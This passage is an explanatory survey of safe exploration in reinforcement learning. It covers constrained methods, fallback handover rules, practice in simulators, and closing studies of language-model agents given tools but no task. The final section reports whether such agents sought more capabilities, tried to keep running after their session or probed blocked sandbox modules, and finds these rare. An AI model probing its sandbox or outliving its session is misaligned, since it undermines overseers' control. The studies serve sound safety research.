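### Learning about policies that the agent may not run

In their main theorem, Huang and colleagues prove that if the error bounds are valid and SWEET stops, then with high probability both the exploration and the final policy are safe. The final policy also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that meets the new limit. This holds for any reward function and any new limit that some policy can meet with a minimum margin.

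This is surprising, because when SWEET stops, it has checked the errors only for policies within the old limit. The best policy for the new task could be one that this limit ruled out. The proof covers this case by mixing the forbidden policy with the baseline. Before each episode, the agent picks the forbidden policy with a small probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. If $\gamma$ is small enough, the mixture meets the limit on average. SWEET has already established that no policy within the limit has a large error, so the mixture's error isn't large. That error is at least $\gamma$ times the forbidden policy's error, so the forbidden policy's error can't be very large either.

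In the proof, the largest error for any policy is at most $2/m$ times the largest error among the policies that the agent may run. With a margin of $m = 0.02$, this factor is 100, so the agent would have to bring the error of the permitted policies down to 0.0005 to guarantee an error below 0.05 for every policy. Huang and colleagues then get a tighter bound by repeating the argument with the least costly policy in place of the baseline.

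The coin toss also shows what kind of safety the theorem provides. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 0.04 and the forbidden policy always causes the worst possible harm, with a cost of 1. An agent that follows the forbidden policy in 5% of episodes has an expected cost of

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.088,$$

which is within 0.09. So once the agent's estimates are accurate enough, it may cause a disaster in one episode out of twenty without violating the constraint.

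### The price in episodes

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper says that safe exploration needs "nearly no" additional data. The table gives their bounds on the number of episodes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. As in the first section, there are $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. The bounds have fewer factors of $H$ than Jin and colleagues' bound, partly because the total reward here is at most 1 and partly because later algorithms were more efficient.

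Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the exploration limit and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap across all the limits the agent might face. The last column uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\kappa = 0.06$ and $\Delta = \Delta_{\min} = 0.08$. These values fit the example above if the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.02.

| Limits | Bound on episodes | Compared with no limit |
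|---|---|---|
| None | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| While exploring | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ | about 260 |
| While exploring, and a different one for the task | $\dfrac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \Delta_{\min}^2} + \dfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$ | about 24,500 |

The title is accurate if $\Delta$ is treated as a constant, because the limit then doesn't change how the bound grows with the number of states, actions or steps. But $\Delta$ can't exceed the limit, so it is always small when the limit is strict. A limit of 0.10 therefore multiplies the bound by at least 100, and a limit of 0.01 by at least 10,000. These are upper bounds, so an agent may need fewer episodes in practice.

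Huang and colleagues also have a version for environments with too many states to count, provided $d$ hidden features are enough to describe how the environment changes ($d$ here is not the safety limit). Without a safety limit, the bound is $H^3 d^4 A^2/\varepsilon^2$. With one, it grows by a factor of $1/\kappa^2$ as well as $1/\Delta^2$, so the bound is much larger when the baseline only just meets the limit.

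*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that explores without knowing how much weight the user will give to each of several objectives, though it observes a reward for each one. The agent also doesn't know the cost function and has to learn it from noisy observations. If it knows a strictly safe policy, it can explore with zero violations, even if it has to estimate that policy's cost. If it doesn't know one, it first has to find one and breaks the limit while searching, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it explores.

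### Optimistic about knowledge, pessimistic about harm

Counting visits to states doesn't work for a robot, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply the same idea to such systems. Their agent, ActSafe, models the environment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an error bar to each prediction. It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}$ of all the models that fit the data and chooses its next policy by solving

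$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, f}\left[\sum_t \lVert \sigma(s_t, a_t) \rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{M}} C(\pi, f') \le d,$$

where $\sigma(s_t, a_t)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the result of an action and $C(\pi, f')$ is the expected cost of the policy if model $f'$ is correct.

The two models $f$ and $f'$ can differ because the agent estimates how much it would learn using the model that predicts the most learning, and estimates harm using the model that predicts the most harm. Suppose three models fit the data so far and predict harm of 0, 1 and 6 for a manoeuvre. With a limit of 4, the agent rejects the manoeuvre, although the average prediction is only 2.3. If more data later rules out the third model, the agent can try the manoeuvre. The exploration rewards in earlier sections are highest where predictions of harm are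 least reliable. ActSafe also favours exploring where the agent is uncertain, but it avoids this problem because uncertainty counts against a policy in the safety test.

ActSafe starts from a set of policies known to be safe and adds policies that are close enough to a safe one. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the safety limit in every episode and eventually performs nearly as well as the best policy it can reach in this way. Their bound on the number of episodes this takes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. A safe policy may also remain out of reach if every path to it goes through unsafe ones.

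The first experiments tested task-free exploration directly. Agents explored a simulated pendulum for ten episodes without a task reward, and swinging it too fast counted as unsafe. ActSafe never swung it too fast, but a version that relied on its average prediction did, and so did OPAX, an algorithm that seeks uncertainty without a safety limit. When the agents then had to swing the pendulum upright, ActSafe earned less reward than the other two.

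As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on three Safety Gym tasks in which a robot sees only camera images. Each episode had 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, and they ran each test with ten random seeds. ActSafe violated the limit much less than three other methods, though it still exceeded it at times, and it scored slightly below the best of them. In versions of these tasks with sparse rewards, it broke the limit only once, in one of the three tasks.

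However, the researchers didn't penalise unsafe behaviour during the agent's 200,000-step warm-up. That is only 4% of the training, but it is when the agent knows least and is most likely to cause harm. Ensuring safety with a randomly initialised neural network is impractical without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, who suggest that the warm-up could be supervised. The agent can also warm up in a simulator. In one test, it trained for 300,000 steps in a simulated environment and then moved to one with different motors and friction. Versions of ActSafe without the pessimism, or without its special optimiser, did not always make the move safely.

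The limit doesn't always make exploration slower. In another test, the agent had to balance a pole on a sliding cart, and moving the cart too far from the centre counted as unsafe. ActSafe needed 1 million steps of exploration to be able to learn the task afterwards, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX probably took longer because it spent time in the unsafe region, which had nothing useful for the task. A limit can therefore save time if it rules out parts of an environment that the later task doesn't need.

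### Handing over in the middle of an episode

SWEET and ActSafe choose a policy before the episode starts and then follow it to the end. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the safe policy take over at any step. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the costs in the current episode. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the agent took that action and then handed control to the fallback. The agent may proceed if

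$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the pessimistic estimate, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10. Ignoring $\gamma$, if the estimate for the next action is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the fallback takes over. The rule works only if the fallback can handle the state the agent has reached; even a cautious driver cannot safely take over a car that is already skidding towards a wall.

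The agent learns its policy by practising in its world model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would step in. The agent is then rewarded with a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. This encourages it to keep control when it can safely do better than the fallback, without treating every handover as a failure.

SOOPER's agents had tasks while they explored. Wendl and colleagues chose this because they consider ActSafe's exploration phase wasteful. The agent first has to learn a separate policy unrelated to its task, and it may perform very badly in the meantime. This objection doesn't apply when the agent has no task yet. The safety theorem for the handover rule holds whatever policy the agent is trying out, so a designer could use the rule with a policy that only seeks information, though the experiments don't test this.

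The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using a fallback trained in an environment that behaved somewhat differently from the one in which the agent then learned. SOOPER kept to the limit throughout in all five, and no other method that kept to it did better. It also kept to the limit in a test with camera images, and in one where the fallback came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it kept to the limit on average and by the end earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback.

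The theorems don't fully cover these results. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, point out that earlier methods usually can't find the true worst case among all the plausible models. These methods approximate it instead, which loses the guarantee. For example, ActSafe's version for camera images multiplies the disagreement between several neural networks by a number the researchers chose, then adds the result to the predicted cost.

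Vignola and colleagues instead draw a finite number of random models and require the policy to be safe in every one. They prove that this works with enough models, but the number required can be very large. Each observation from their race car contains 45 numbers. If the state were also described by 45 numbers and the prior model were accurate to within a standard error bound of 1, their formula would require at least 18 billion models for 95% confidence. They report that far fewer are enough in practice. On the real car they used a small set of neural networks, which kept the cost within the limit, while an agent that relied on the average prediction incurred higher costs.

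### What an average limit permits

All of these guarantees limit the expected cost of an episode, so "zero violation" doesn't mean zero harm. The race-car result has the same limitation, as do SOOPER's simulated tests, which average costs over 128 runs.

The problem is especially bad for long explorations. For example, an agent might explore a small application with 100 screens and 10 possible actions on each, in episodes of 10 steps. If the baseline is harmless, the limit is 0.10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Huang and colleagues' bound allows about 20 billion episodes, ignoring constants. With an expected harm of 0.10 per episode, the limit permits as much total harm as 2 billion episodes of the worst possible harm.

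Tightening the limit makes this worse. With a limit of 0.05, the bound rises to about 200 billion episodes and the permitted harm to 10 billion disasters. Each episode is safer, but the agent needs enough more episodes that the total harm rises. An actual agent might finish far sooner than the bound suggests, but nothing in SWEET keeps the harm per episode well below the limit, because it always picks the most informative policy allowed. Anyone who uses such a method should limit the total harm as well as the harm per episode.

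A limit of zero would solve the problem, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. SWEET can't use a limit of zero because its baseline's average cost must be strictly below the limit. ActSafe can, and did in its pendulum experiment. But under the theorem, adding a new policy uses up part of the limit, so with a limit of zero the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do as well as the policies it started with.

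Li et al. offer limits for individual steps as well as for whole episodes, but the per-step limits are also averages. A limit of 0.01 at the fifth step permits a disaster at that step in one episode in a hundred. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list stricter limits on individual states as future work.

Another criticism, from *Learning When Not to Learn*, is that methods with a safe fallback generally assume a maximum harm per step and a baseline with a known amount of slack. Together, these assumptions let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability, as in the coin toss above. The paper proves that if harm has no maximum, an agent that acts without first checking how unfamiliar its situation is can have an infinite expected loss, even if it acts with only a small fixed probability.

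SWEET requires someone to decide what counts as a cost of 1. If losing the whole customer database counts as 1, one misdirected email might count as 0.0001, and a limit of 0.10 would permit a thousand such emails per episode. If one misdirected email counts as 1, losing the database counts as no worse than that email. Separate limits for different kinds of harm would help, and Li and colleagues' method supports them.

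### Which assumptions hold for software?

The safe baseline is the easiest of the assumptions to satisfy in software. A car on a motorway can't safely just stop, but an agent in accounting software can usually do nothing, or only read, without harming anyone. There are exceptions, such as opening a message, which may mark it as read. Still, a short script of harmless steps is much easier for an engineer to check than a driving policy.

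A correct cost function is harder to provide. SWEET gives its agent the cost of every action in every state, which would require knowing what every button does before exploring. Li and colleagues' agent only has to observe costs as they occur, which is more realistic for deleted records or money spent, because a program can count them. But if the designer forgets to include emails, the agent can send any number of them and the theorem still holds. The designer can add a cost for emails when the task arrives on Tuesday, but suppliers will already have received the ones sent on Monday.

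The assumptions about the environment fit software worst. An application has too many states to count. Instead of counting states, ActSafe and SOOPER assume that the environment is smooth, so that a small change in an action causes only a small change in the result. This is reasonable for turning a steering wheel, but in software, moving the mouse by a few pixels can mean clicking "Delete" instead of "Download". A language model may correctly predict what both buttons do, but these methods also need a valid bound on the prediction's error, which the model doesn't provide.

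*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits risk by comparing how often a new policy and a safe reference policy would choose each action, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. This comparison is possible for a language model because it assigns a probability to everything it writes. If the reference policy causes harm in 1% of cases and the new policy never chooses any action more than three times as often as the reference does, the new policy causes harm in at most 3% of cases. The method uses records of the reference policy to calculate how far the new one may depart from it for a given level of risk, then rejects actions that depart too far.

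They tested their methods on medical question answering, choosing which data to label and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make. All three tests gave the agent a task, and the method has a drawback when there is none. It caps the probability of each action at a multiple of the reference policy's probability. If the reference policy only reads and never presses "Send", that cap is zero, so the new policy can't press it either. The method also limits average loss and assumes that loss has a maximum.

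Finally, like Jin and colleagues' method, most of these methods assume that each episode starts afresh, which isn't true of live accounting software. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem. A copy of the software that an engineer can reset would satisfy the assumption, but most mistakes in the copy would be harmless anyway.

SOOPER's handover rule could still be useful in live software without its theorem. An engineer could count the records that an exploring agent has changed, add a cautious guess for the next action, and switch the agent to read-only access when the total reaches a fixed budget. This would cap the countable damage if the guess is high enough. The rule could also be applied to an agent that had learned elsewhere how to explore, though without any guarantee. But the budget can't prevent damage from the first press of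 an unlabelled button unless the guess for unknown buttons is high enough to forbid pressing them.

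## Can an agent practise safe exploration first and use it later?

An agent that can't tell what an unlabelled button does could press it in a simulator first, where mistakes do no harm. It could also learn a general policy for exploring without causing damage, then use it in the real environment. The methods in the previous section need someone to supply a safe fallback, and practice is one way to produce it.

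Two connected 2023 studies led by Qisong Yang at Delft University of Technology developed this idea for agents that practise without a task. One describes how to train the exploration policy, and the other describes how to use such a policy to protect a learner once it is given a task.

### Covering as much as the limit allows

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, train an agent to maximise state entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its time, while keeping its average harm within a limit. They call the method Constrained Entropy Maximization. The agent gets no task reward, but it observes a safety cost $c_t$ at every step. If $\rho_T$ describes how the agent divides an episode of $T$ steps among the states, on average, the problem is

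$$\max_{\pi}\ H(\rho_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

Yang and Spaan count every cost in full, instead of giving later costs less weight as many methods do, because a limit such as an electric car's battery capacity applies to the whole trip.

Consider again the house with four rooms, one of which contains an open stairwell. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each step in the stairwell room costs 1, and the limit is 5. The agent can then spend at most 5% of its time there. The best it can do is to use all of that 5% and divide the rest evenly among the other three rooms, which gives an entropy of

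$$-0.05 \ln 0.05 - 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{3} = 0.150 + 1.092 = 1.242 .$$

| Policy | Time in the stairwell room | Entropy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all rooms evenly | 25% | 1.386 | 25 |
| Best policy within the limit | 5% | 1.242 | 5 |
| Never enter the stairwell room | 0% | 1.099 | 0 |

Cutting the time near the stairwell from 25 steps to 5 lowers the entropy by about 0.144, and cutting the last 5 lowers it by the same amount. The first few visits to a room add the most entropy, so the agent gains a lot by using its whole allowance. A designer who sets a limit of 5 should expect about 5 dangerous steps per episode.

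### A price on harm that adjusts itself

To enforce the limit, the method puts a price $\omega$ on harm and adjusts it during training. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the states and costs.
2. The algorithm compares the average total cost per episode, $\bar{C}$, with the limit and updates the price, using a step size $\lambda$:
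$$\omega \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \omega + \lambda(\bar{C} - d)\right).$$
3. It changes the policy in small steps that raise the entropy and lower the cost, with the cost weighted by $\omega$. It stops when the new policy's pattern of visits differs from the old one's by a set amount.
4. It discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

The algorithm estimates entropy from nearest-neighbour distances. As a compromise, the policy updates in step 3 give later costs less weight, because total costs over a long episode vary so much that they would make the updates unstable. The penalty per unit of cost still depends on the full costs. Yang and Spaan show that this compromise leads to essentially the same solution if episodes are long enough.

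In the four-room house, suppose $\omega$ starts at 0, $\lambda$ is 0.001, and the policy adapts fully in each round. At first the agent covers all the rooms evenly, so its average cost is 25. This is 20 over the limit of 5, so $\omega$ rises to 0.02. The best policy then spends 4.3% of its time near the stairwell, slightly less than the limit allows, so $\omega$ falls a little. It eventually settles near 0.0185, where the average cost equals the limit.

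The penalty in this example rises only after the agent has broken the limit. Before the first update, the agent spends 25 steps of every episode near the stairwell. The method therefore produces a policy that is safe at the end of training, but training should take place in a simulator because the agent breaks the limit while it learns.

### Five simulated environments

Yang and Spaan tested the method in five simulated environments, with ten runs in each. In the simplest, the agent moved around a flat area with a hazard in the middle. In two others, it drove a car in a valley or a cart carrying a pole, and driving too far counted as unsafe. The last two came from Safety Gym. One had a simple robot among hazards and a vase, and the other had a car among fixed hazards, moving obstacles and a button it should not press. Each unsafe step had a safety cost of 1 in all five environments.

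They compared their method with three others. MEPOL maximises state entropy with no safety limit. The other two are versions of the SAC-λ algorithm, which makes the agent's *actions* as random as possible within a limit. One of these also has a novelty reward like the one Seo and colleagues used.

| Method | Exploration | Final safety |
|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | Wide in all five environments | Broke the limit |
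| SAC-λ | Poor in three of the five | Kept to the limit |
| SAC-λ with a novelty reward | Generally better, but poor in the same three | Kept to the limit |
| Constrained Entropy Maximization | Wide | Kept to the limit |

The cautious methods did poorly in the flat area and in both Safety Gym environments. Random actions don't guarantee wide coverage, because a robot that keeps changing direction may stay close to where it started. Maps of the final policies in the three simpler environments showed that MEPOL also covered the dangerous areas, while the SAC-λ agents left safe ground unexplored.

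This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to explore widely and safely without a task, but it applies only to the final policies. The agents exceeded the limits during training.

If the weight given to safety keeps changing during training, it can also be hard to know when to stop. Wolf and colleagues compared their penalty method with a tuned algorithm that, like Yang and Spaan's, alternates between improving the policy and adjusting that weight. In a grid world, 97% of the policies their method saved late in training exceeded the safety limit by no more than 0.1, compared with 65% of the other algorithm's. With a cart and pole, the figures were 97% and 70%. If Yang and Spaan's method oscillates in the same way, a designer who stops training at the wrong moment could take an unsafe policy into the real environment. Wolf and colleagues didn't test that method, but they describe it as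 heuristic because it lacks a global guarantee.

The authors' own guarantee also depends on practice runs that use few resources. Their bound requires about a million times as many runs to make the result ten times more accurate, though they suspect that far fewer would be enough.

### A guide and a student

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) use a practised explorer (the *guide*) to protect another agent (the *student*) while it learns a task. The guide trains without a task, in a simulator that measures how unsafe its behaviour is. To make it explore, they reward it for the distance it moves at each step. After training, the guide stays fixed and can help students with many different tasks.

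When the task arrives, the student learns as follows:

1. The student controls the agent at the start of each episode.
2. At the first safety cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
3. The student learns from everything that happened, including the guide's actions. The algorithm reweights this data, because the student might have acted differently.
4. The student also earns more for actions that the guide would be likely to take.

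Apart from a term that keeps its actions varied, the student's reward at each step is

$$r_t + \beta \log \pi^{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward and $\pi^{\text{guide}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the guide would choose the same action. An action that the guide would choose half the time costs the student $0.69\beta$, and one that it would choose once in a hundred times costs $4.6\beta$. The weight $\beta$ rises while the student is unsafe and falls once it is safe, so the student imitates the guide less as it improves.

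The researchers tested this on three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten runs each. The easiest had one fixed hazard, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase that moved to new places before every episode. Only the guided student and a method that relied on an expert already trained on the real task stayed within the limit throughout training. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early on, and in the hardest task they never became safe.

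Students that started with a practised policy and continued learning were no safer than agents that started from scratch, and sometimes did worse. The guide and the student had to share control. Training was safe when the guide chose every action, but the student didn't learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. A student that chose every action itself broke the limit early in training.

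How quickly and safely a student learns also depends on its guide. Yang and Spaan used three different explorers as guides for two Safety Gym tasks. Students guided by MEPOL, which ignores safety, learned the tasks quickly but were hardly safer than students without a guide. Students guided by SAC-λ, which is safe because it barely moves, stayed safe but performed worse than agents that learned from scratch. Students guided by Constrained Entropy Maximization learned quickly and stayed within the safety limit.

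The handover rule protects less well against irreversible actions, because the guide takes over only after the agent's first unsafe action. A robot that touches the edge of a hazard can back away, but in the accounting software the first unsafe action might be an email to every supplier, which can't be unsent. SOOPER, from Wendl and colleagues, hands over to a fallback before a risky action, and in principle a practised explorer could be that fallback.

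### Learning to recognise danger

An agent can also carry over a warning system from practice instead of a policy. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier to recognise when a collision was close. Their agent practised for 4,000 episodes in a 10-by-10 grid with a moving obstacle. They marked the states that had led to a collision within two steps, and the classifier learned to recognise similar states from the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and obstacle were facing.

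The agent then learned to reach a goal in three new 15-by-15 grids. Whenever the classifier raised an alarm, a fixed fallback policy moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or made it wait. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs, for two standard learning algorithms.

| Grid | Q-learning | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA | SARSA with classifier |
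|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the classifier also reached the goal more often. But only the fallback policy could use the "do nothing" action, so some of the improvement may have come from the option to wait. The classifier was wrong about 8% of the time in practice. Even a collision rate of 6.2% means about 124 collisions in 2,000 episodes. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in highly sensitive areas such as medicine.

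*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses a similar idea in grids with lava. The agent stores 100 unsafe states and learns to measure how closely a new state resembles them. If the resemblance is too strong, the agent usually replaces its exploratory action with one based on what it learned in earlier grids.

Mani and colleagues give the agent more detailed information. After each episode, their algorithm counts how many steps separated each state from the next unsafe one. A neural network learns to predict how likely different numbers of steps are, and the agent receives this prediction along with its normal observation. The agent can then learn to tell risky states from safe ones, though no rule forces it to avoid the risky ones.

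In one test, a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. It dropped the pen 6,667 times during training with a standard safe-learning algorithm, but 4,797 times with the safety predictions, and it earned over 70% more reward with them. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and the total penalty for unsafe behaviour fell by about a quarter. These agents learned their safety predictions during the task. Thousands of failures would also still be far too many outside a simulator.

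The researchers also tested whether the predictions would carry over to a new task. They trained the network on a button-pressing task, then gave it to an agent that had to reach a goal. The agent learned faster and became safe sooner than one without the predictions. But if the network stayed fixed, the agent eventually performed worse than one that had learned its safety predictions in the new task, because the hazards there followed a different pattern. Continuing to train the network closed the gap.

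The predictions also miss disasters that are many steps away. An agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in disaster is already trapped, but the network rates its position as safe. A button that schedules an email to suppliers for next month would pose the same problem.

### Collecting the practice data automatically

Some methods learn from recorded runs which states are safe, then explore only from those states. Engineers usually have to write a program for each task to produce these recordings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) had an agent produce them instead. The agent spent 4 million steps learning four distinct behaviours in a simple two-dimensional world with a block in the middle. The researchers sorted the results into 100 runs that reached a goal and 100 that hit the block. The learner needs both kinds to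 find the boundary of the safe region.

A second agent that trained on these recordings took longer to learn the task than one that trained on recordings from hand-written programs. But after 50 more episodes, it had identified a larger safe region, probably because its data was more varied.

The method still depends partly on the task. The first agent tended to get stuck on the block, so the researchers had to give it a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting the block. They also used the distance to the goal to steer its exploration. Their results show that an agent can collect its own practice data in a simple environment, but they don't yet show that it can do so before anyone knows the task.

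They also found that too little data can make an agent stop exploring. In a version of the same world with camera images, an agent with fewer than 125 recordings never learned to reach the goal. Each failure shrank the region it considered safe, until it stayed at the starting point. When the researchers deleted batches of recent unsuccessful episodes from its memory, 25 recordings were enough. But deleting those episodes may also remove useful warnings. Lipton and colleagues found that their agents returned to hazards once examples of those hazards had dropped out of memory.

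### When the simulator is wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real environment under three conditions. The agent must have the same actions in both, the real limit must be at least as high as the simulated one, and the simulator must preserve everything that affects future costs. To state the third condition, let $\Xi(s)$ be the simulated state that corresponds to the real state $s$. Then

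$$\Xi(s) = \Xi(s') \ \Rightarrow\ Q^c_{\pi}(s, a) = Q^c_{\pi}(s', a)$$

for every policy $\pi$ and action $a$, where $Q^c_{\pi}(s, a)$ is the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. In words, if two real situations look the same in the simulator, they must be equally dangerous.

A copy of the accounting software without a mail server breaks this condition. In the real software, pressing "Send" emails every supplier if the mail server is running and does nothing if it is down. The copy does not distinguish between these two situations and assigns no safety penalty to either.

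In the four-room house, such errors can lead to a real cost of 25, five times the limit. If the simulator leaves out the stairwell, every room appears safe, so the agent covers all four evenly, with a simulated cost of 0 and a real cost of 25. If the simulator includes the stairwell but assigns it a cost of only 0.2 per step, covering the rooms evenly has a simulated cost of exactly 5. This is within the limit, but the real cost is again 25.

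A designer can correct the second error by lowering the simulated limit from 5 to 1, which brings the real cost back to 5. But no limit can correct the first error, because the simulated cost is zero whatever the agent does.

The guide can make a missing hazard more dangerous. The student gets more reward for imitating the guide, so it learns to treat the stairwell room as safe. If the real environment records a cost when the student enters, control passes to the guide, which spends a quarter of its time in that room. A separate fallback such as read-only access wouldn't share the guide's mistake.

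Researchers have made more progress with simulators whose physics is slightly wrong. A common technique, *domain randomisation*, trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with different values for properties such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that this alone can still lead to unsafe behaviour. Its method uses the variation between simulators to estimate how far they might be from reality, and builds that uncertainty into the safety constraint. The paper reports that two kinds of real robot stayed safe and still performed well with this method.

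Wendl and colleagues state the required assumption explicitly. If $\mu_0(s, a)$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $f(s, a)$ is what happens on average in reality, someone must know a bound $u(s, a)$ such that

$$\left| f(s, a) - \mu_0(s, a) \right| \le u(s, a).$$

The fallback policy must then be safe for every environment within that bound. This works well for a race car whose tyres grip a little less than expected. Choosing a bound is much harder for a mail server that the simulator doesn't contain.

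In Yang and colleagues' study, the simulator and the real task shared the same safety rules by design, so the successful transfers don't test whether practice helps when the rules change. The researchers acknowledge that in that case, practice may provide no useful information about safety. Entezami and colleagues' new grids were larger and had different layouts, but the danger was still an obstacle moving up and down.

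Practice copies of software are especially likely to lack the real system's hazards, because engineers make them harmless by disconnecting them from email, banks and other outside services. An engineer can instead connect the copy to a fake mail server that records a penalty for every message it receives and delivers none of them, so the engineer doesn't need to know which buttons send email. But someone still has to think of every kind of harm in advance. If nobody adds a fake bank, the agent can practise making payments without any penalty.

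## What do language-model agents do when they have tools and no task?

The agents in the last few sections explored because a reward or an algorithm made them do so. A language model without a task usually has neither, so its behaviour is hard to predict, and researchers have to give it tools and watch what it does. Several have done this, in settings that range from a private notebook to the open internet.

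### Ten cycles with a notebook

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next. Its only tools were a searchable memory and a way to message a human operator, who answered briefly.

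The 18 runs fell into three groups:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, using OpenAI's o3, invented a variant of an algorithm modelled on ant trails, in which a "negative pheromone" marks paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea and, because it couldn't run code, found four bugs by working through the program step by step.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead.
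- In seven runs, the agent wrote about its own nature, with topics such as identity, memory and consciousness.

What the agents did depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 did each of the three things once.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is weak evidence of restraint, because there were only 18 runs. Even if each run had a 15% chance of such an attempt, there would be none in 18 runs about 5% of the time. The study also could not have shown harm to anyone outside it, because an agent with only a memory and an operator can't delete a customer's record or email a supplier. The prompt called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, which may explain why all the agents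 kept busy.

### Among public-service files

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of invented records for agents to work on: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward staffing, a college's course catalogue and a municipality's water monitoring. Each folder contained problems that an attentive employee might notice, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. The agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run restricted Python code, or finish. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it.

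Each of ten models ran 15 times under each of four prompts in each folder, for up to 50 turns per run. Three of the prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files. Across all 2,400 runs, including those with a task, the agents spent 84.1% of their 93,594 turns exploring. About a third of that exploration was rereading files.

The 1,800 open-ended runs ended as follows:

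| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote no file and continued until the turn or time limit ("idle") | 80.3% |
| Read at least five records, wrote nothing and finished | 2.7% |
| Wrote only boilerplate, such as a "hello world" file | 6.3% |
| Wrote something checkable that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote at least one file that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

The agents labelled "idle" were usually reading, so the label is slightly misleading. For example, an agent in accounting software could open every payslip and still be labelled idle.

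In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. It had no tool for asking anyone, so Kozachek and Srivastava recorded an agent that would have asked as doing nothing. Some of these agents might have written to someone if they'd had access to email.

An explicit task reversed the pattern. The table below also includes a later test in which nine of the original models received a vaguer instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing.

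| Instruction | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "See what needs doing" | 90% | 19% |
| Write a summary | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Half of the agents with a task never opened the records, while almost all of those without one did. Having a task led agents to produce more but explore less. The vague instruction changed little, which suggests that these models need to know what to produce, not only where to look.

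Agents tested the limits of the environment in only 0.7% of all turns, and most of those turns involved reasoning about Python modules that the sandbox blocked. They made few attempts to escape. Kozachek and Srivastava compared the open-ended runs with earlier runs of the same models and prompts in a nearly empty sandbox. Agents tested limits 0.34 times per run when they had records to read and 0.87 times per run in the nearly empty sandbox. An agent that behaves well in a full folder may therefore behave differently when it has little to read.

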